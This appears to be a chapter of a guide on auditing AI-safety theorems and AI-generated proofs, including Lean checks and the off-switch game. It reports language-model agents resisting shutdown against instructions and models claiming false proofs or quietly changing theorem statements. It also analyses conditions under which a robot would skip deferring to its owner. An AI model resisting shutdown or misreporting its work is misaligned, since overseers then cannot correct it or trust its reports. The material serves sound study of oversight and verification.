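No number is both at least 20 and at most 10, so the hypotheses contradict each other. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the procedure can prove the theorem just by finding this one. It could prove just as easily that the robot has a million collisions. The theorem is true but vacuous, because no robot satisfies its hypotheses.

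Listing a proof's axioms does not reveal a false hypothesis, because a hypothesis is part of the theorem's statement. In *What lean can't do* (Young, 2022), Yakov Pechersky answered a beginner's question by proving that 3 = 4 from the hypothesis that 1 = 2. Lean reported that the proof used no axioms.

The test for this kind of vacuity is to exhibit an object that meets all the hypotheses. Here nobody can, which exposes the mistake. If the author had meant to write 100 instead of 10, the test would be easy to pass:

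```
example : ∃ charge : Nat, 20 ≤ charge ∧ charge ≤ 100 :=
  ⟨50, by decide⟩
```

This means that a suitable charge exists, such as 50. With the corrected hypothesis, however, Lean would reject the original proof because none of the hypotheses concerns collisions.

Contradictions are often harder to see than this. Suppose a theorem assumes that the robot's charge is a whole number, that it falls in every round, and that it never reaches zero. Each condition sounds reasonable, but no battery can meet all three if the rounds go on forever. In a long development, the conditions may be in different files. A reader should also ask for an example that resembles a useful system. If the only robot that meets the hypotheses is one that never leaves its charger, the theorem is not vacuous, but it doesn't help the warehouse owner.

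### Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians had to apply these checks to a proof that nobody could read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean without a readable paper.

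Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out four questions to ask about any such code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, credits them to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

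The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour.

Only the first question needs human judgement about meaning, and in this case there was little to read. Experts had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The statement is that if the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and returns another, is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

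The condition about 1 shows how a small detail can go wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the construction. *The Twenty Lines*, Artificial Wasteland's clause-by-clause reading of the formal statement, recounts that Loeffler's first version lacked the condition until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem at 1. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. The value is not 0, so the condition makes no difference.

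To answer the third question, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. This rules out the possibility that the code changes the meaning of a term in the theorem somewhere in its 17 million lines.

Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check on university servers, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The nanoda checker accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million declarations the theorems rely on. Five days after the original proof was posted, Anthropic staff posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that this version proves the same statements and that six kernels accept it.

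People still do not understand the proof well. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not yet prove any of them outright. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and absorbing its proof, and that mass-produced proofs bypass this process. This is a good argument about understanding but a much weaker one about correctness, because the same process missed the errors in the OAEP and OCB2 proofs. On the day the Riemann proof was certified, a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis also appeared online. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

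### What formalising exposes in published proofs

Some mathematicians formalise a proof because they doubt it. In December 2020 Peter Scholze proposed a Lean project to check a proof that needed validating, and volunteers finished it in July 2022. AI has since made such checks far quicker.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification lists every finite simple group, and these are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by company staff, turned this proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

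Most of the problems the formalization exposed in the published articles were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. But 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found an issue in a published argument for the theorem and used a different one. Cook (2026) concludes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

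This is somewhat reassuring for a reader of safety theorems, because experts had relied on the classification for decades and its conclusion survived many local errors. But the many group theorists who used the classification could have noticed a false consequence, and most safety theorems have had far fewer users. A missing hypothesis that is harmless in group theory could also be serious in a safety theorem if that hypothesis fails in deployment.

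### How often formal statements miss their target

Recent audits suggest that mismatches between papers and their Lean code are common when AI produces both. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that for about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper. A reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code covered every main result, though OpenAI had not claimed this.

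*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found inconsistencies across papers from OpenAI and Axiom Math and 29 other AI-assisted proofs, but it does not give a rate. The group built a tool called HumanLean to make formal proofs easier to compare with papers. Reviewers found no mismatches in nine papers that the group formalised itself. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If a quarter of such formalisations contained a mismatch, a sample of nine would still have no mismatches about 8% of the time.

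Careful authors make these mistakes too. The website Artificial Wasteland checked the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. *The Footprint Moved*, its account of the audit, reports that six kernels accepted every file, but that thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files prove.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof published with it. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean check provides no assurance about the written argument, which most people will read and may try to adapt. A mismatch in the statement is worse, because the computer has then checked a different theorem.

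Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This worst-case result rules out a perfect automatic translator for all mathematical writing, but people can still carefully check one short statement.

### Settled and disputed definitions

Number theorists agree on what the zeta function is, so they can compare a formal definition with the standard one. When definitions are too long to check this way, a proof of the theorem can provide some evidence that they are right. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and at the time of the Xena post about it, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If the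 code had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the statement false and impossible to prove.

A definition of "safe" that is too weak often makes it easier to prove that a system is safe, so a successful proof is no evidence that the definition is right.

In alignment, people also often disagree about the definition. Someone could formalise the power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues, and Lean would confirm the argument that swaps rewards between outcomes. Researchers would still disagree about whether an agent's average achievable reward should be called power, and whether we can learn anything about trained systems by swapping rewards. Shah's coherence theorem would also pass, and the list of axioms would not show the assumption of complete preferences built into it.

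A formal language's conventions can also introduce errors. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero. Suppose someone defines a warehouse robot as safe if it has fewer than one collision per thousand deliveries. A robot that hits three people before completing its first delivery has a collision rate of 3/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, so the robot counts as safe. Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures leaves out one extension of the Riemann hypothesis for a similar reason. The company's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* explains that Mathlib's version of the relevant function returns 0 in places where its defining sum breaks down, which would create zeros that do not exist.

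A reader can test a disputed definition on cases with clear answers. A definition of "safe" should exclude the robot that hits three people and include at least one robot that does useful work. The reader can also remove the clauses one at a time, as *The Twenty Lines* does for the Riemann hypothesis. A clause may be unnecessary if removing it allows no dangerous system to meet the definition. If a dangerous system meets the full definition, the definition needs another clause.

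## Recognising mathematics that only looks rigorous

Few readers will formalise a new paper's theorems before deciding whether to take them seriously. A paper's appearance used to help them decide, because writing thirty pages of definitions, lemmas and proofs took training and months of work, but in 2026 it can take an afternoon. The AI systems that prove major theorems can also produce papers that look just as formal but establish very little, especially if the person prompting them can't tell the difference. AI authorship is therefore poor evidence for or against a paper, and readers have to test the text itself.

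### What archives and forums screen for

Archives and forums filter out some submissions, but mostly for other faults. arXiv, the server where many mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Gault (2026). Its moderators are volunteers, and since October 2026 it has limited each author to two papers a month. It still received a record 42,152 papers that October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

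arXiv also suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) describes the evidence it requires, such as references to papers that do not exist, or a leftover note in which the model tells the author to fill in the real numbers. These rules catch carelessness. A paper with genuine references and a definition that assumes its own conclusion would pass. Computer scientists who submit a review article or an opinion piece must now also show that it has passed peer review, 404 Media reports. Research papers do not face this requirement, which may give people with an opinion about AI a reason to present it as a theorem.

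LessWrong, a forum where a lot of AI safety research appears, focuses on who takes responsibility for a text. Its earlier rules, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, banned AI text from first-time writers and told established users to vouch for everything they posted. They also suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words, or over three hours on a 10,000-word paper. Newer rules require users to put AI-written text in labelled blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector. The moderators argue that readers assume a post states what its author believes, and that people often can't defend sentences they didn't write.

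Critics reply that good automated research now has to be right and also overcome readers' suspicion. They have a point about proofs, which anyone can check without trusting the author. The moderators' reason is stronger for definitions, because if a paper defines "safe" in an odd way, somebody should be able to explain why.

### Signs that the notation does no work

The examples below are invented, but each has the structure of an argument that can fill a whole paper.

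Suppose a paper defines a robot as autonomous if no operator can stop it, then proves that no operator can stop an autonomous robot. This theorem only repeats the definition. It seems informative because "autonomous" normally describes a robot that works without step-by-step instructions, and many such robots have a stop button. To apply the theorem to a real robot, someone must first show that no operator can stop it, which is what the theorem seemed to prove.

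Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The theorem does not support the argument that a network's weights must settle on stable values because training changes them continuously. Nothing in that argument keeps the weights inside a ball, and without that condition a continuous rule can move every point, as adding 1 to every weight does. Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that training ever reaches the fixed point. People often misuse Gödel's and Rice's theorems, on the limits of proof and of program analysis, in the same way.

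Suppose a paper defines risk as R = C²/S, where C is capability and S is safety effort, and concludes that catastrophe is inevitable because capability is growing faster than safety effort. The paper gives no units for C or S, no reason for squaring C, and no argument that a large R leads to catastrophe. Its argument would be just as strong without the formula.

Suppose a paper argues, *"For every monitor, there is a harmful action that it misses. Monitoring therefore cannot prevent harm."* The premise rules out only a perfect monitor. A monitor that misses one harmful action in a billion is consistent with the premise and could still be useful. The step from "not always" to "never" is easy to miss when several pages separate the premise from the conclusion.

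When several proofs of the same conclusion share a doubtful premise, the additional proofs add much less support than they seem to. Suppose a paper claims that three independent proofs, from energy use, route planning and scheduling, show that warehouse robots cannot be safe, but each proof assumes that a safe robot must foresee every obstacle. If each proof had a 0.5 chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail only one time in eight. But if the shared premise has a 0.5 chance of being false, all three fail at least half the time.

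### A triage order

It makes sense to begin with checks that are quick and often decisive. The times below are rough estimates for a reader with some undergraduate mathematics checking a thirty-page paper.

1. Find the main theorem and the sentence in the abstract that it is supposed to support (2 minutes). If there is no precise statement, treat the paper as an essay.
2. Put the definitions into the theorem and see whether it still claims anything (5 minutes).
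3. Try the theorem on a trivial system, such as one that is always switched off or has a single adjustable number (10 minutes).
4. List the axioms and assumptions. Look for the conclusion among them, and for premises that several proofs share (10 minutes).
5. Look up the conditions of every famous theorem the paper invokes (15 minutes).
6. Read the main proof line by line, checking the direction of each inequality and each "is contained in" (1 to 3 hours).
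7. Ask a specialist, or have the proof formalised (days).

The first five steps take about 40 minutes. A theorem that fails one of them needs repair before it is worth reading further, though other theorems in the same paper may be fine.

### An audit of *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap*, a 2025 paper on safety-critical AI, is a good one to practise on. It claims in its abstract to give "five independent mathematical proofs" that alignment is impossible. The first concerns ReLU networks, a common type of neural network built from the function max(0, x), and concludes that the safe policies among them have measure zero.

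Measure generalises length, area and volume. A set of numbers has measure zero if we can cover it with intervals whose total length is as small as we like. If we draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of landing within 0.001 of 1/2 is 0.002. This chance shrinks towards zero as the margin does, so the probability of drawing exactly 1/2 is zero. But anyone can choose 1/2 deliberately, and training a network is more like choosing than like drawing at random, because each step moves the network towards a target. If we allow some tolerance and accept any number within 0.01 of 1/2, even a random draw succeeds 2% of the time.

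So the theorem would show little even if it were true, and by the paper's own definitions it is false. A network's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its decision switches. Its margin is the distance from that boundary to the nearest input the network might receive, and the network counts as "ε-robustly safe" if its margin is at least ε. The proof relies on the margin changing continuously with the network's parameters. But continuity implies that if some network has a margin of 2ε, all sufficiently small changes to its parameters leave the margin above ε. That network is therefore in a ball of safe networks, which has positive measure. The proof wrongly assumes that an arbitrarily small step is also large enough to bring the margin below ε.

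A trivial system shows the same thing. Suppose a robot's sensor gives readings x between 1 and 2, and the robot moves if max(0, x − t) is positive, where t is the network's only parameter. The decision boundary is at t. With ε = 0.1, every t from 2.1 upwards counts as safe, and so does every t up to 0.9. These intervals have positive length, so the set of safe parameters does not have measure zero. The example also shows a problem with the definition, which depends only on distance from the boundary and not on harm. A robot with t = 3 never moves and one with t = 0 always moves, but both count as safe.

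The paper's experiment also conflicts with the theorem's claim that safe policies have measure zero. Of 50,000 randomly drawn linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 0.01, where a set of measure zero should have produced none. At that rate, someone drawing policies at random would find a safe one after about 270 tries on average. The paper's estimate for a network with a million parameters is around 2^1,000,000 tries. The policies in the experiment were very simple, so the rate is weak evidence about large networks.

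A later theorem is meant to extend the result to any positive tolerance. Its proof picks a tolerance δ smaller than ε, then treats the policies with error at most ε as a subset of those with error at most δ. This is backwards, because a policy with error at most ε can still have error greater than δ.

The next claim is that training will almost never reach a safe policy. It rests on three axioms. The first is that a training path starting outside the safe set almost never enters it. The other two ensure that training starts outside, so the axioms already contain the conclusion. The paper defends the first axiom with transversality theory, which shows that "generic" curves miss sufficiently thin sets. But a training path is not a generic curve, because it follows a slope. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up near the lowest point, even though that point has measure zero.

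The paper's statistical barrier includes a bound on what a system can learn from finite data, and that bound also assumes that safe policies are this rare. The barrier about training uses the same premise, so three of the five "independent" barriers include theorems that depend on it.

Two other theorems fail quick tests:

- For any list of alignment techniques, some policy supposedly stays unsafe under all of them. The paper counts as a technique any rule that turns one policy into another. One such rule discards the policy and returns one that always gives a safe default answer, which the proof itself uses as an example of a safe policy. The result is safe whatever the original policy was, so the theorem is false for any list that includes this rule.
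- Another theorem hides catastrophic behaviour behind a cryptographic function, so that finding it would supposedly require breaking the cryptography. But the construction makes the policy catastrophic on about half of all inputs. Ten random tests would miss this only about once in a thousand attempts.

The result about verification is sound. Checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, which roughly means that it is as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables. No known method for that problem is always fast. The proof builds a policy that behaves safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. It also covers error tolerances below 1 in 2^m, where m is the number of bits in the input.

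The paper applies this to a tolerance of one in a billion, which it predicts society will demand of powerful systems. But 2^30 is more than a billion, so the proof covers that tolerance only for systems with at most 29 bits of input. Such a system has at most about 540 million possible inputs, and a computer can test them all.

The paper also argues that worst cases matter more for advanced AI, because a capable system with bad goals may search for situations in which its safeguards fail. This concern is reasonable and does not depend on any of the theorems above.

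According to the acknowledgements, language models helped develop the proofs. That is no reason to mark the paper down, since people also reverse inclusions when working without them. A Lean version was in progress when the paper appeared. Lean would reject the reversed inclusion, but it would accept the theorem about training paths because that theorem follows from its axioms.

### Asking a model to check the proof

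An AI model can do most of this triage in minutes, but its answer may depend on how the reader asks. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) measured how often models will "prove" false statements. It used a language model to turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements, which a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad reviewed. It then asked eleven models to prove the resulting 501 statements. Another model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 240.

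Of the eleven models tested, GPT-5 did best, but it still produced bogus proofs for 28.5% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.1%. On problems that asked for a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version 47% of the time when the original was too hard for it to solve, compared with 21% when it could solve the original. A reader is therefore most likely to get a bogus proof for the questions that are hardest to check.

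The wording of the request also affected how often models went along with false statements. A small model, Qwen3-4B, went along with 55.5% of them. When Petrov and colleagues asked it to prove the opposite of each statement, which was true, it tried 97.7% of the time, so it was mostly following the request. Telling models to check the statement before proving it helped, and cut the rate at which DeepSeek-V3.1 went along with false statements by about 34 percentage points. It is probably wise to ask for a proof in one conversation and a refutation in another, then compare the two.

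Newer models do much better, though not all of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a harder test that uses research-level claims. Since August 2026 the claims have been real conjectures or predictions that a recent paper refuted, so a model cannot spot them as clumsy alterations. A response earns 3 points for pointing out that the statement is false, 2 for admitting that it has no proof or has changed the statement, 1 for proving a slightly different statement without saying so, and 0 for claiming to have proved the original. A model that always declined to answer would score 66.7%.

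In August, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra claimed no false proofs in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and reported that it could not prove it in the other 91. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 54.2% in August and 39.8% in October, both well below the score for always declining. Every open model also scored below that level, though some came close. A score that low means that a model often claimed false proofs or quietly changed the statement. Quiet changes are especially dangerous when checking a safety theorem, because a small extra assumption can be the one that fails in deployment.

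Both tests use false statements, but many weak safety theorems are true. Their weakness is in a definition or in what the abstract concludes from the theorem. A model that never claims to have proved a false statement could still correctly prove that no operator can stop an "autonomous" robot and not mention that the theorem is empty, so a reader has to ask about that separately.

### Trusting alignment research done by AI

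The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes empirical alignment research from conceptual work. People can evaluate empirical research much as they do in other sciences, by running experiments and checking whether predictions hold. Conceptual work, such as deciding what counts as a safe system or which threats matter, gives much less feedback, and experts often disagree about it. Carlsmith therefore expects conceptual work to be harder to automate safely.

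Safety theorems are partly conceptual, so Lean can check their proofs but not whether their definitions and modelling claims are right. If AI systems write both the definitions and the proofs, a steady supply of verified proofs could give a misleading impression of progress when nobody has examined the definitions as carefully. The people overseeing such work should probably spend most of their time on the theorem statements and the definitions they use.

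A model may stop searching for a proof early, and its answer may not show how hard it tried. GPT-6 Astra admitted that it could not prove 91 of the BrokenArXiv statements, but those statements were false, so no proof existed. When a statement might be true, the same admission could just mean that the model gave up too soon.

Low effort by a model matters when a search finds nothing, but it does not affect a proof that passes a proof checker, which is correct regardless of effort. A model's report that it found no flaw in a safety argument, no counterexample to a guarantee or no way around an impossibility theorem is only as reliable as its search. If the question is purely mathematical, a reader can reword the problem, rename the variables and ask again, preferably with a model from another company.

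## Testing whether the assumptions hold

Some of a theorem's assumptions nearly always fail for a real system. The reader has to work out which of these failures matter, in three steps:

1. List the assumptions, including the unstated ones.
2. Sort them by how much depends on them and whether anyone can test them.
3. Weaken each one slightly and see what happens to the conclusion.

### Listing and sorting

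Stated assumptions usually follow "if" or "suppose" in the theorem. Others are in the definitions, as the assumption of complete preferences was in Shah's coherence theorem. More are in the description of the model, including how many agents there are, how many decisions they make, what each agent knows and what their actions cost. To find the rest, it helps to invent a story in which the theorem is true but the real system still fails, like the one about the warehouse robot that stops in an aisle because its gauge is wrong.

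Each assumption then belongs to one of four kinds:

- Harmless simplifications. A theorem might treat every route as a whole number of metres long, and nothing important changes if one is 40.5 metres.
- Essential assumptions that someone can test. An engineer can measure whether a full battery lasts one delivery.
- Essential assumptions that nobody can test yet. The theorem may need next year's battery, which does not exist, to wear out as slowly as this year's.
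- Assumptions that already contain the conclusion. A proof that the robot never hits anyone might assume that it always stops in time.

Some assumptions look harmless but turn out to be essential, as happened with John von Neumann's proof about quantum mechanics. A good way to find out whether an assumption is essential is to weaken it and check whether the theorem still holds.

### Weakening

You can weaken an assumption by replacing "always" with "99% of the time", "exactly" with "to within 1%", or one decision with two. If a full battery lasts one delivery 99% of the time, the robot has at most a 1% chance of stopping in an aisle on any given delivery, so the conclusion has weakened about as much as the assumption. But over 100 deliveries, the chance of at least one stop could be as high as about 63% if the failures are independent. The theorem is then useful only to an owner who can tolerate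 a few stops.

Other conclusions collapse. In OCB2, a single exception to the rule about masks was enough for an attacker to forge a message.

To show that a conclusion fails under a weaker assumption, a reader needs an example where that assumption holds but the conclusion is false. Being unable to prove the theorem under the weaker assumption isn't enough, because it may still be true. The weaker assumption should also reflect the ways the real system will fail, which may be through deliberate attacks rather than random errors.

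### The dispute about unrealistic assumptions in economics

Economists have debated for decades whether false assumptions discredit a model. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a model by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, not by how realistic its assumptions are. He gave the example of a model in which an expert billiard player works out every angle with the formulas of physics. The model may predict the player's shots very well, although no player does these calculations.

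*Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) objects to how people use this argument. It calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have only a doubtful connection to the real world but people apply its conclusions there anyway. Such a model may begin as a "bookshelf model", which only explores what follows from some assumptions. Its terms seem related to the real world, and its assumptions are just realistic enough that readers don't dismiss them (Pfleiderer, quoted in Foss, 2014, *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*). Someone then cites the model as a reason for a policy. If a critic questions the assumptions, the model's defenders can reply that it was only a theoretical exercise.

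Pfleiderer proposes checking a model against what we already know about the world before using it to give advice. A model that fails this check does not deserve equal standing with its rivals just because nobody has run a decisive test. *Chameleon models* (2014), a post on the blog mathbabe, adds that assumptions matter more when the stakes are higher.

Pfleiderer's check is a better guide than Friedman's test for most safety theorems, because readers can apply it before a theorem's predictions come true or fail. Friedman's test needs predictions that can be compared with events, and many safety theorems are about systems that nobody has built. Researchers can test today's systems instead, but they then have to assume that future systems will behave the same way. If the theorem is about preventing an irreversible disaster, waiting to see whether its prediction comes true defeats the purpose.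 Friedman was still right that a false assumption can be harmless. The weakening test makes Pfleiderer's check less severe by letting a reader keep a model whose false assumptions turn out not to matter.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyzes when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for its owner, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the owner, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the owner to either approve it or switch the robot off.

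Suppose the action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.8 and −15 with probability 0.2, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 on average. If the robot defers to an owner who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is worth +10, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The difference of 3 is the average loss that the owner's veto prevents.

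The main theorem generalises this example. If the owner always judges correctly, deferring is at least as good as the robot's other options, whatever the robot believes about the value of the action. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good.

Sorting the assumptions gives a mixed picture:

| Assumption | Kind |
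|---|---|
| Switching off is worth exactly 0 | Harmless, because only the difference between the options matters |
| The owner always judges correctly | Essential, and testable on tasks with known answers |
| The owner knows everything relevant that the robot knows | Essential, and partly testable |
| Asking is free, and there is only one decision | Essential, and testable |
| The robot has sound beliefs about what the owner might want, and maximises expected value | Essential, and hard to test in advance |
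| The robot wants what is best for its owner | Contains much of the conclusion |

The theorem is still informative under the last assumption, because a well-meaning robot could be too sure of itself to ask. But a developer who could reliably build a robot with this aim would already have solved much of the safety problem.

The game also shows why experiments on current systems are hard to interpret. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) cites studies in which language-model agents resisted shutdown to finish a task, even after explicit instructions to allow it. The theorem assumes that an agent wants what is best for its user and is unsure what that is. Nobody has shown that these agents meet that assumption, so their resistance does not refute the theorem, and for the same reason a model that allows shutdown does not confirm it.

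### When the owner makes mistakes

Suppose the owner errs with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − q and a bad one with probability q, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.2 × 15 × q = 8 − 11q

With an error rate of 1%, this is 7.89, which is still much better than 5. It falls below 5 once the error rate q exceeds 3/11, or about 0.27. For this robot, with these beliefs, the conclusion weakens gradually as q rises.

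But the theorem is about every possible belief, and that claim collapses. If the robot would otherwise act, deferring stops being worthwhile once q exceeds

average loss / (average gain + average loss)

Here the average gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the average loss is 0.2 × 15 = 3. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, the average loss shrinks to 0.15 and the threshold drops to about 1.5%. A robot that is confident enough will do better by not deferring, however small the error rate.

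Neth (2025) makes this point in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Alice. The assistant believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, but less than 40 if her answer misleads the assistant more than about 1.2% of the time. People mishear each other, change the subject and deceive themselves about what they want, so an error rate of 1.2% does not seem high.

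The kind of mistake an owner makes matters as well as the rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any belief and for separate error rates on good and bad actions. In the example with +10 and −15, deferring to an owner who never approves a bad action but vetoes 40% of good ones is worth 4.8, so the robot acts without asking. Deferring to an owner who never vetoes a good action but approves 90% of bad ones is worth 5.3, so the robot defers. Because the robot can bypass a careful owner and consult one who approves almost everything, a proof that it defers does not show that oversight prevents harm.

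These calculations treat errors as equally likely whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a more forgiving model, in which the owner approves an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The number β measures how error-prone the owner is. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones, and an owner with β near 0 is almost always right. Agrawal and colleagues found the exact boundary for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Deferring is at least as good as the alternatives if and only if

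|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

A robot with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10 defers as long as β is at most 10. An owner with β = 10 vetoes an action worth +10 about 27% of the time. If the robot learns more and its standard deviation halves to 5, it defers only if β is at most 2.5, and an owner with β = 2.5 vetoes the same action less than 2% of the time. So the more certain the robot is about what its owner wants, the more accurate the owner has to be for the robot to defer. Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

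Perhaps a robot should overrule an unreliable owner. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. They study a robot that receives repeated orders and learns from them what its owner wants. They prove that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. In every other case, always obeying loses some value.

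Neth accepts that a robot with reasonable beliefs may be right not to defer. But the off-switch game was attractive because the robot would defer to its owners, so designers would not have to specify human values correctly. Once owners make mistakes, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about those values, which are probably just as hard to specify. This seems to be the most serious objection to treating the theorem as a guarantee for real systems.

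Neth also distinguishes deferring to a person from learning from them. The assistant in the hotel example would be willing to hear Alice's answer, since free information cannot make an ideal reasoner worse off on average. But if 2% of answers are misleading, it will book the hotel whatever she says. Real systems are not ideal reasoners, because exact updating on evidence is too slow for any known computer on large problems. An agent that doubts whether it will update correctly may sometimes be right to refuse free information.

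Neth sees a general dilemma here. Strong assumptions allow interesting guarantees but may not describe real AI agents, and weakening them to cover more agents leaves little that can be proved. The thresholds above partly address this by replacing the assumption that the owner never errs with a number that someone can measure. But the thresholds still depend on the robot's beliefs, which are harder to inspect.

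### When the robot and the owner know different things

In the original game the owner knows at least as much as the robot. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and keep the owner perfectly rational. In one of their examples, an assistant has some code for deleting files from its owner's computer. The owner knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

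| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the owner learns nothing about the code. The owner refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. Over the four cases, this plan averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The owner still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the plan is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best plan. So an assistant with exactly the same goals as its owner sometimes acts without asking, even when the owner is perfectly rational.

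If the assistant could describe the code, the owner could approve only the two good combinations, which would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it observes, always deferring is among the best plans. But partial improvements in information or communication can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asks when the owner sees only the first digit of the version number. If the owner sees the full number, the value of the best plan rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking. Adding a single message to the assistant's limited vocabulary can also take it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

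This complicates the weakening test. Deference doesn't increase steadily between the extremes of an owner who knows everything and an owner who knows nothing, so the reader has to test the level of knowledge that the real owner will have, not just the extremes.

### Repeated decisions, costs and several robots

The post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, weakens three assumptions: that there is only one decision, that the human is rational, and that feedback is free. (CIRL is the wider framework that includes the off-switch game, and a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.) Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot can take an action worth −1 or another worth +1. It proposes the −1 action, and the owner tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action is bad, but shutting down would lose 99 chances to do something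 better, so it stays on and proposes the other action next. Letting the owner also answer "wait" fixes this, because an order to shut down then means that no available action is worth taking, and the robot obeys.

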